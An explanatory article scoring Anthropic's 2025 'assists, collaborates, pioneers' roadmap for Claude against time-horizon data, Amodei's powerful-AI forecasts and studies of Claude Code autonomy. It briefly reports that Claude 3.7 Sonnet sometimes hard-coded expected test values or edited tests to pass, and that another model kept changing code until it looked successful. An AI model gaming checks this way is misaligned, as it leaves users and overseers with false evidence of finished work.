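# Anthropic's 2025 roadmap for Claude: assists, collaborates, pioneers by 2027

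## What the February 2025 graphic said and how it was read

Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a family of language models that people use for writing, research and programming. On 24 February 2025 the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and placed a small timeline near the end of the announcement. The timeline has three stages: Claude assists people in 2024, collaborates with them in 2025 by doing hours of work on its own, and pioneers in 2027 by finding solutions that would have taken teams of people years.

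The graphic is a forecast with dates, so it can turn out right or wrong. It is also product marketing, and Anthropic did not define the terms in it. As of December 2026, the first two dates have passed and the third is less than a month away. Whether Claude has kept to the schedule depends largely on how one reads the schedule, so the exact wording matters.

### The wording

The graphic appears under the heading "Looking ahead" in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic gave dates and other specifics only in the graphic. The surrounding text describes the new products in general terms, as a step towards systems that can "truly augment human capabilities".

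Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a news item for marketers, reproduced much of the captions. According to the captions, Claude helped people do their current work better in 2024. In 2025, under "collaborates", it would do "hours of independent work for you". The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code* reported that the caption put this work at the level of human experts. In 2027, under "pioneers", Claude would find "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems that would have taken teams years to achieve".

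The graphic has no entry for 2026. It goes from hours of work in 2025 to work that would take a team years in 2027, so readers had no intermediate point at which to check whether Claude was on schedule.

Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of Claude relations, posted the same forecast in plain sentences, and *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a long review of the release, reprinted them. Albert called 2024 the "assist phase" and wrote that in 2025 Claude "will do hours of expert-level work independently" and collaborate alongside the user. Albert then wrote, "By 2027, we expect Claude to find breakthrough solutions". Two of the small changes in wording affect the scoring. A discovery in November 2027 would satisfy the graphic but would come almost a year late on a strict reading of "by 2027". Albert also wrote "will" about 2025 but "we expect" about 2027, which suggests less confidence in the later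 stage.

### What Anthropic released that day

Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, meaning that it could either answer at once or first work through a problem in written steps. The company had optimised it somewhat less for mathematics and computer science competition problems, and more for the tasks businesses use models for. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of real software issues, the model solved 63.7% of the 489 problems that would run on Anthropic's machines. The figure rose to 70.3% when Anthropic had the model make several attempts in parallel and used a scoring model to choose among them.

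Anthropic released the model alongside a limited research preview of Claude Code, a tool that developers run from the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The tool let Claude search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and upload the result to GitHub, where programmers store and share their work.

Anthropic reported that in early testing Claude Code finished in a single pass tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. It published this figure on the same day it forecast hours of work, so the figure serves as a starting point for the forecast. It is limited evidence, though, because Anthropic did not report how many tasks it had tried, how often the tool failed or how it had arrived at the 45 minutes. Anthropic also advertised Claude Code as "keeping you in the loop at every step", which falls short of independent work, and listed support for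 long-running commands among the improvements still to come.

### Agents and time horizons

Claude Code is an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Where a chatbot would suggest a fix for a bug, an agent opens the files, looks for the fault, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In early 2025 such runs were still fairly short. On TAU-bench, where agents handle tasks such as airline customers' requests, Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 100 steps, but most runs ended in fewer than 30 and only one went past 50.

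Long tasks are hard for agents because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete 74% of 30-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, sums up this decline in a single number called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a job that takes a programmer two hours counts as a two-hour task even if the agent finishes it in ten minutes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half by this kind of measure.

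The choice of success rate changes the number enormously. Suppose that for some agent the odds of failure double whenever the task doubles in length, and that it succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks:

| Length of task for a person | Odds of failure to success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 to 8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
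| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 33% |

This agent has a horizon of four hours at 50% reliability, one hour at 80%, and about two and a half minutes at 99%. An advertiser could truthfully say that it does four hours of work, even though a cautious manager would have good reason not to leave it unsupervised for five minutes.

More generally, if the success rate on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). The table uses *k* = 1. A gentler slope pushes the two horizons further apart, and the slope looks gentle in everyday use. In Anthropic's analysis of a million transcripts from customers' software in November 2025, reported by The Decoder, Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks under an hour, well short of 80%, and about 45% of those over five hours.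 Claude graded the results itself and customers chose the tasks, so these figures are not time horizons in METR's sense.

### What would count as coming true

The 2025 caption makes four claims: Claude does tasks that take hours, it does them independently, its work is expert-level, and this happens in 2025.

"Hours" could mean the time the model spends running or the hours of human labour it saves. The second reading is better because Anthropic stated its own 45-minute baseline in manual work, and because an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. However, Anthropic gave no success rate, and the agent in the table above passes if the required rate is 50% but fails if it is 80%.

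It is also not always obvious whether a task is finished. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety and testing document Anthropic published with the release, reports that after several failed attempts at a coding problem, the model sometimes wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its output. An automatic checker would pass such a run even though an engineer who read the code would reject it.

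"Independent" is even vaguer. It could mean only that a person writes the instructions, goes away and reviews the result, or it could mean that Claude also plans and checks the work. Albert's sentence doesn't settle which, because it describes Claude as working both independently and alongside the user. What a model can do alone may also differ from what people let it do. Anthropic treated these as separate questions in a later study of Claude Code sessions, saying that benchmarks indicate how autonomous the tool could be, while records of use show how much its users steer it.

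Anthropic did not specify the experts' profession or their rank within it. Most of the evidence in the release concerned programming, but the caption does not limit the claim to programmers. A model could match a competent software engineer in 2025 and still fall far short of a good tax lawyer. The date is also imprecise, since "in 2025" could mean a single demonstration in December or routine use from the spring.

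The 2027 caption is harder to score, mainly because nobody can observe how long a team "would have taken" if Claude had not found the answer. The age of a problem is a poor guide, since one that stood open for forty years may have had nobody working on it for thirty-five of them. Specialists in the field are the obvious judges, but they can disagree, and Anthropic did not appoint any.

The claim is also larger than it may first appear, since five people working for two years put in ten person-years, or about 480 working weeks. *When AI builds itself* extended the trend in task length and concluded that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, which is much less work. Either the graphic was more ambitious than Anthropic's later extrapolation, or the 2027 stage relies on shortcuts, where an answer takes years to find but is quick to write down given the right idea.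 A short counterexample to an old conjecture would qualify, but a new drug would not, since trials take years however good the idea was.

It is also unclear how much of a discovery must be Claude's own work. If any discovery made with Claude's help counted, the 2027 stage would be no different from the 2024 one, in which Claude helps people do their own work better. If Claude had to choose the problem, solve it and verify the answer without human involvement, very little would qualify. A workable test between these extremes is who supplied the decisive idea, though that can be hard to establish afterwards, even among human collaborators. Because "solutions" is plural, one success may not be enough. The forecast is also specific to Claude, so a discovery by a rival company's model could not fulfil it, though it would bear on whether the forecast was reasonable.

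Anthropic gave no probabilities for the graphic's predictions, didn't explain how it had chosen the years, and didn't specify how to test whether the predictions had come true. Albert's "we expect" is the closest it came to stating a level of confidence, and that could mean 55% or 95%. Anyone scoring the graphic therefore has to choose how to read it first, and a generous reading can be the main reason it scores well.

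### First reactions

The tone of the graphic struck some readers as much as its content. Nearcyan, a commentator on AI, welcomed Anthropic's choice of verbs such as "collaborates" and "pioneers", and added that Nearcyan's own version would have left people "terrified". Nearcyan had tested Claude Code for weeks before the launch and called the new Claude the best model in the world, so the remark was not hostile. It was a fair observation, because the verbs are mild words that could describe a colleague, while "pioneers" stands for the claim that software will do work that takes research teams years, and do it faster. Another reader, Greg Colbourn, asked only, "And the year after that?" *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* quoted both replies without comment.

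Paul Roetzer, the founder of Marketing AI Institute, read the 2027 stage as basically an assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive that year, meaning AI better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This goes further than the caption, since a system could solve a few hard problems in one science and remain poor at much else. The reading is easier to defend as an account of the industry's mood, because Roetzer was placing the graphic among similar statements from other large laboratories, whose predictions were converging on 2027. Roetzer also thought Anthropic was hyping the release.

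The Decoder put the forecast under the heading "Allegedly still 2 years until AI breakthroughs". Its article treated the 2025 caption as a claim about what Claude could already do, rather than what it would do by December. That reading is understandable, because Anthropic published the graphic in February 2025, within the period the caption covers, and used it to promote a product on sale that day. The article also reported that Anthropic was aiming for revenue of up to $34.5 billion by 2027, the same year as the forecast breakthroughs, up from a projected $3.7 billion in 2025.

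The vocabulary also appeared in sales material. Amazon, which offered the model through its cloud service, quoted Anthropic's head of revenue, Kate Jensen, on AI systems that can "truly collaborate with humans on our most important challenges". Jensen used the 2025 stage's verb, "collaborate", to describe an ambition similar to that of the 2027 stage.

On the day of the release, the blogger nihaljn accepted that current models could automate a great many human tasks but called "Claude pioneers" the open-ended part. The blogger argued that training a model amounts to fitting a curve through existing knowledge, so the model can fill gaps between known points, but pioneering would require going beyond them. Reinforcement learning might be an exception, the blogger allowed, because a model that learns by trial and reward is not limited to imitating what people have written. The post concluded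 that time and experiment would tell. A solution that specialists recognise as new would count against the objection.

Others distrusted this kind of forecast because of who was making it. In a March 2025 link post, the programmer Simon Willison explained that he usually ignores heavily future-facing statements from AI laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy (Willison 2025). He was responding to a different Anthropic forecast, in which co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses that term for systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Willison made a partial exception for Clark because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

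## How it fits Dario Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI

The forecast Clark repeated to Politico came from Amodei, who had defined powerful AI in an October 2024 essay, four months before the graphic. Powerful AI would be a much bigger event than either stage of the graphic, and Anthropic gave it an earlier date than the 2027 stage.

### The dates and how firmly Anthropic held them

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use every tool a remote worker has, such as a keyboard, a browser and video, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it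 can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. Most of the essay is about what might happen in the five to ten years after it arrives.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, a few weeks after the graphic, in policy recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares the company's versions of the forecast. In the submission, Anthropic anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and would arrive "during this Administration", so before January 2029. In its blog post about the submission,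 Anthropic wrote "we expect" instead of "could", changed the date to late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay for a claim that the essay doesn't make.

Clark's version was in between. He called it a "notion" that Anthropic had, but in the passage Willison quoted he went on to say that the systems "will be built" and would be able to operate drones and robots. According to Greenblatt, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like this view.

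Amodei had given a wider range in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70 or 80% confidence. Anthropic's official date therefore matched only the early end of his range.

In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition of powerful AI word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he tied the forecast to scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if those laws held for "only a year or two longer".

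| Date | Who | Window implied | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | 2026 at the earliest | "could", or much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | Late 2026 to early 2027 | "we expect" |
| March 2025 | Amodei at CFR | Early 2027 to early 2029 | 70–80% |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "decent chance" |
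| June 2026 | Amodei | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "likely" if scaling laws hold |

In twenty months, the near end of Amodei's window moved from 2026 to the middle of 2027, so powerful AI stayed one to two years away in his forecasts. His wording became more confident over the same period, which is consistent, since someone can become surer that something will happen while expecting it later. But the shifting dates make his personal forecasts hard to prove wrong. Only the March 2025 blog post gives a window narrow enough to end soon, and by June 2026 Amodei's own estimate of a "year or two" fell after that window.

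In his most recent forecast, in September 2026, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, and he called for an immediate slowdown in AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*; CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). In January he had dismissed substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable". If developers did slow down, powerful AI could arrive later than he predicted even if he was right about the technology. The same applies to the roadmap graphic's forecast for 2027.

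### Powerful AI and the 2027 stage

The graphic and the powerful AI forecast overlap, but different things would have to happen for each to come true. Roetzer treats them as one prediction by reading "pioneers" as artificial general intelligence.

The 2025 stage corresponds to the low end of one property in Amodei's list, the ability to do tasks that take hours. The 2027 stage resembles another, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. Powerful AI also has to be better than Nobel laureates in most fields, a requirement of breadth that isn't in the graphic. It has to work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of fast copies, too. The 2027 caption requires neither, since Claude could solve a problem that would have taken a team years while working slowly, at great expense and with daily checks from a mathematician.

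Powerful AI would almost automatically reach the roadmap's 2027 "pioneers" stage. Five copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would get through two years of a five-person team's thinking in one to ten weeks. In some fields they would then have to wait for things that Amodei said intelligence cannot hurry, such as cell cultures, missing data and clinical trials. Even so, he thought many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology, which he put at about one a year, at least tenfold.

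The graphic's 2027 caption can come true even if the March 2025 forecast fails completely. Claude's mathematical discoveries of 2026 may or may not satisfy the caption, but they could do so without Claude being able to run a laboratory or write an extremely good novel. The two forecasts therefore need separate scores. The graphic is the more cautious one, with a lower bar and a later deadline.

### The prediction about code

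At the CFR event, Amodei also made a much shorter-term prediction. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and that in twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant. He added that human programmers would still have to decide what to build, fit it together with other people's code and judge whether the design was secure.

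Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true, although he found the situation somewhat complicated. The best figures since then are Anthropic's own. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported 90% by January 2026. The merged-code figure probably understates Claude's share a little, because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by people.

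Amodei was therefore roughly right about his own company, but his date was some months too early. If he meant programmers everywhere, September 2025 was far too soon. Even Anthropic, which makes the tool and has every reason to use it, does not appear to have clearly reached 90% by then. His forecast of "essentially all" code by March 2026 was also wrong by the count of merged code.

The prediction is less informative about powerful AI than it sounds. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, testing, meetings and review. If AI wrote every line instantly, the engineer would do about 1.7 times as much work. In a January 2026 footnote, Amodei called writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole job "very different things". Greenblatt cited Anthropic's own records, in which employees estimated in autumn 2025 that Claude sped up their work by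 20 to 40%, when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

Counting lines of code gives higher estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company said almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues rejected, used standard economic models to estimate the productivity gain from the eightfold figure. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The true increase in early 2026 was probably between twofold and fourfold, which is large but far from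 enough to replace the researchers.

### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt considered powerful AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He objected to the early 2027 date, to which he gave a probability of about 6%, and to Anthropic publishing a forecast that nobody could check until it was nearly due.

Greenblatt first turned Amodei's description into observable criteria. In his version, powerful AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would. It can also do virtually all the research that doesn't require being there in person for a given company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year, and proposed to call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do these things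 by the start of July 2027. Because Anthropic had been vague about probability, he assumed it meant about 50%.

He then worked backwards to find what 2026 would have to look like. His starting point was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and he compressed its timeline to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. This gave him a set of milestones:

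| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt set these milestones, and Anthropic never endorsed them. Anthropic could reply that it expected a sudden breakthrough rather than smooth progress, but that defence would be awkward given its talk of steady exponential progress.

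Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in the aggressive timeline. He thought that by December 2026 AI would be speeding up engineers by about 1.75 times and typically completing tasks that take people nearly a day, roughly what the aggressive timeline required in March. His main evidence was the trend in METR's time horizon, which, if extended to the end of 2026, gave 16 hours at 50% reliability but only 3 hours at 80%. He suspected that real work inside an AI company was harder than METR's tidy, easily checked tasks, so he halved METR's figures when estimating what AI could do there.

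He also doubted that faster engineering would make the forecast come true. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times faster, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because research also depends on other things. He thought it reasonably likely that once AI could do all the engineering, it would take another year or more before it could do nearly everything else.

### How 2026 compared

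The 16-hour projection came true about eight months early. According to Anthropic, METR found in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, found that the horizon of recent models was doubling about every three and a half months, down from seven. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold before.

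By Greenblatt's halving rule, 16 hours on METR's tasks is 8 hours of real engineering, or one working day. So in the spring Claude was close to the March milestone of the aggressive timeline and well ahead of Greenblatt's expectations. Even a doubling of engineers' speed would also have exceeded his forecast for the end of the year.

The next milestone, two weeks of work by June, was much more demanding. Two weeks is 80 working hours, which by the same rule requires a METR horizon of 160 hours, ten times the spring figure. METR had no tasks long enough to test this, but Anthropic's own extrapolation put tasks lasting weeks in 2027, at least half a year after the milestone. If the horizon started at 16 hours in April and doubled every four months, it would reach 64 hours in December, which halves to 32 hours, or about four working days. This is several times longer than Greenblatt expected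 but far short of "many months".

Fully automating AI research also takes judgement about what to try next, and the evidence on Claude's judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and showed Claude the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

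The most direct check on the pace of research came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

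METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

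Taken at face value, these figures count against part of Greenblatt's argument. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is adding about 70% to Anthropic's speed. Greenblatt had thought that would require engineers to work ten times faster, and had given such a speed-up a 15% chance by the end of 2026. Anthropic's researchers reported a speed-up closer to fourfold. Perhaps AI helps with more than engineering, for instance by choosing and running experiments, or METR's estimate may be too high. The estimate's range is wide enough to allow either explanation.

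Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for this kind of acceleration as an early warning. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

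According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. In any case, doubling the pace of research is much easier than doing the research without people, and in August Anthropic was not prepared to say publicly that it had achieved even that doubling.

Greenblatt was therefore too pessimistic about the trend, but so far he looks right about the date, though his deadline is still seven months away. He had said in advance that he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% if AI in June 2026 were tripling engineers' speed and usually completing tasks of several weeks.

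## The 2025 stage: did Claude do hours of expert-level work on its own?

By the end of 2025, Claude could do hours of software work with a success rate of about 50%. It clearly reached that level only in November, with Claude Opus 4.5. How independently it worked and how close it came to an expert depended much more on the kind of work and who was checking it.

### Time horizons in 2025

METR measured most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised several of the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170.

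| Model | Released in 2025 | 50% horizon, original | 50% horizon, revised | 80% horizon, original | 80% horizon, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 min | 1 h | 15 min | 10 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 1 h 15 min | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 21 min | 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 1 h 54 min | 1 h 41 min | – | 19 min |
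| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 2 h 2 min | – | 21 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 27 min | 42 min |

The hour and a half that Anthropic later quoted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the top of METR's original range of 28 to 94 minutes.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also very uncertain. METR's original 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the revised one runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. In METR's note on the limits of the measure (2026), one of its researchers admitted that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR then found a mistake in its statistical model. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at a little over four hours. Other reasonable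 ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which would still leave it at about three and a half hours.

No Claude model of 2025 came close to doing hours-long tasks with 80% reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's original 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models. METR now thinks its method underestimates the 80% horizon, because a few odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. But even the most favourable alternative only doubles the horizon, which would raise 42 minutes to 84.

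Under METR's model, the revised figures imply that Claude's chance of completing a two-hour task rose from about 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 66% with Opus 4.5. But in the raw results, Opus 4.5 solved only a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen, according to a commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum discussion of the original estimate. METR had few long tasks, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5 and estimated the length of the rest.

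### Long runs

Anthropic advertised much larger numbers. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model could work continuously for several hours. *Introducing Claude 4* cited the Japanese technology company Rakuten, where Claude had spent seven hours restructuring open-source code "independently". In September Anthropic said it had seen Sonnet 4.5 stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours.

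An Anthropic case study describes what appears to be the same run at Rakuten. Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer, asked Claude Code to add a technical feature to vLLM, an open-source library with 12.5 million lines of code. Naruse wrote no code during the seven hours but "provided occasional guidance", so the result, though impressive, falls slightly short of seven hours of independent work.

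These figures are running times, so they can't be compared directly with time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can also be a sign of trouble. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, one user complained that when a task was based on a mistaken assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5 would keep changing code for a long time until something looked like success, while Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked. Most users would prefer that the model stop, even though the run is shorter.

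Anthropic also didn't report how many attempts at long runs failed. Opus 4's 50% horizon was well under two hours, so the Rakuten run was probably unusually good, and the guidance may have helped.

Ordinary runs were much shorter than these records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code from the moment it started on an instruction until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. One run in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and longer than about 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic concluded that users were giving Claude less freedom than it could handle. That is plausible, since the increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. But the data cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out automated jobs, which may have run the longest.

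### How independent it was

Anthropic's engineers had early access to the tools and strong reasons to use them. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Anthropic (2025) found that staff used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and that it had made them 20% more productive.

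The transcripts show that people stepped in less often between February and August. Claude's longest chain of actions without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, counting actions such as editing a file or running a command. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become somewhat harder.

Yet more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Some may have read this strictly, as work that needed no checking at all. But the interviews also suggest limited delegation, with staff handing over tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check and keeping most design decisions for themselves. One security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have spotted the problem.

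The survey probably overstates how useful Claude was. Respondents weren't anonymous, enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. On the other hand, the survey predates Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

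Claude's success rate on open-ended work was low in late 2025, though. Anthropic later reported that the rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, which implies about 26% in November 2025. This is one of the closest available measures of independent work, because a session counted as successful only if another copy of Claude judged that Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

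Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how users and Claude divided the work in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. More than half of that period falls after the end of the 2025 stage. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

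Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions on average, with about five for users who seemed to be novices at the task and twelve for experts. Sessions with novices ended in verified success only 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Success counted as verified only with evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but experts may still have chosen tasks that suited Claude better. If task choice doesn't explain the difference, part of what looks like Claude's independent work depended on the person giving the instructions.

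The title of the 2025 stage, "Claude collaborates", therefore describes the year better than its caption does. Claude did most of the work between instructions, while people chose the goal, answered questions and checked the result.

A model with a 50% success rate may be more useful for delegation than that figure suggests. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If Claude's failures were similarly concentrated, a user who learned which tasks suited it could get a success rate well above 50%. That might explain why Anthropic's engineers found Claude so useful while fully delegating so little work to it.

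### Whether the work was expert-level

METR compares AI agents with skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. These professionals are experts in an ordinary sense, but they start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

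In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff also thought Claude's code was still somewhat worse than their own, though some disagreed. The code often worked, but good code also has to be easy for another engineer to understand and extend.

Three outside tests from 2025 compared AI with professionals more directly, and they gave very different answers.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) was the study most favourable to Claude. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same field compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI used for its main comparison, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time, the best result of any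 model tested. OpenAI had no commercial reason to favour a competitor.

The result is close to parity, but the tasks came with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt at each, with no client to consult and no later round of revisions. Appearance also affected the result. OpenAI noted that Claude was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better on accuracy.

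The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its 240 projects included architecture, animation, audio and game design, and half of them had taken a freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met that standard on 2.1% of projects, or about five. The best agent in the original test met it on 2.5%. Common problems included missing pieces, unusable files and amateurish quality.

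*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of whether AI saved experts time. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and for each task the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

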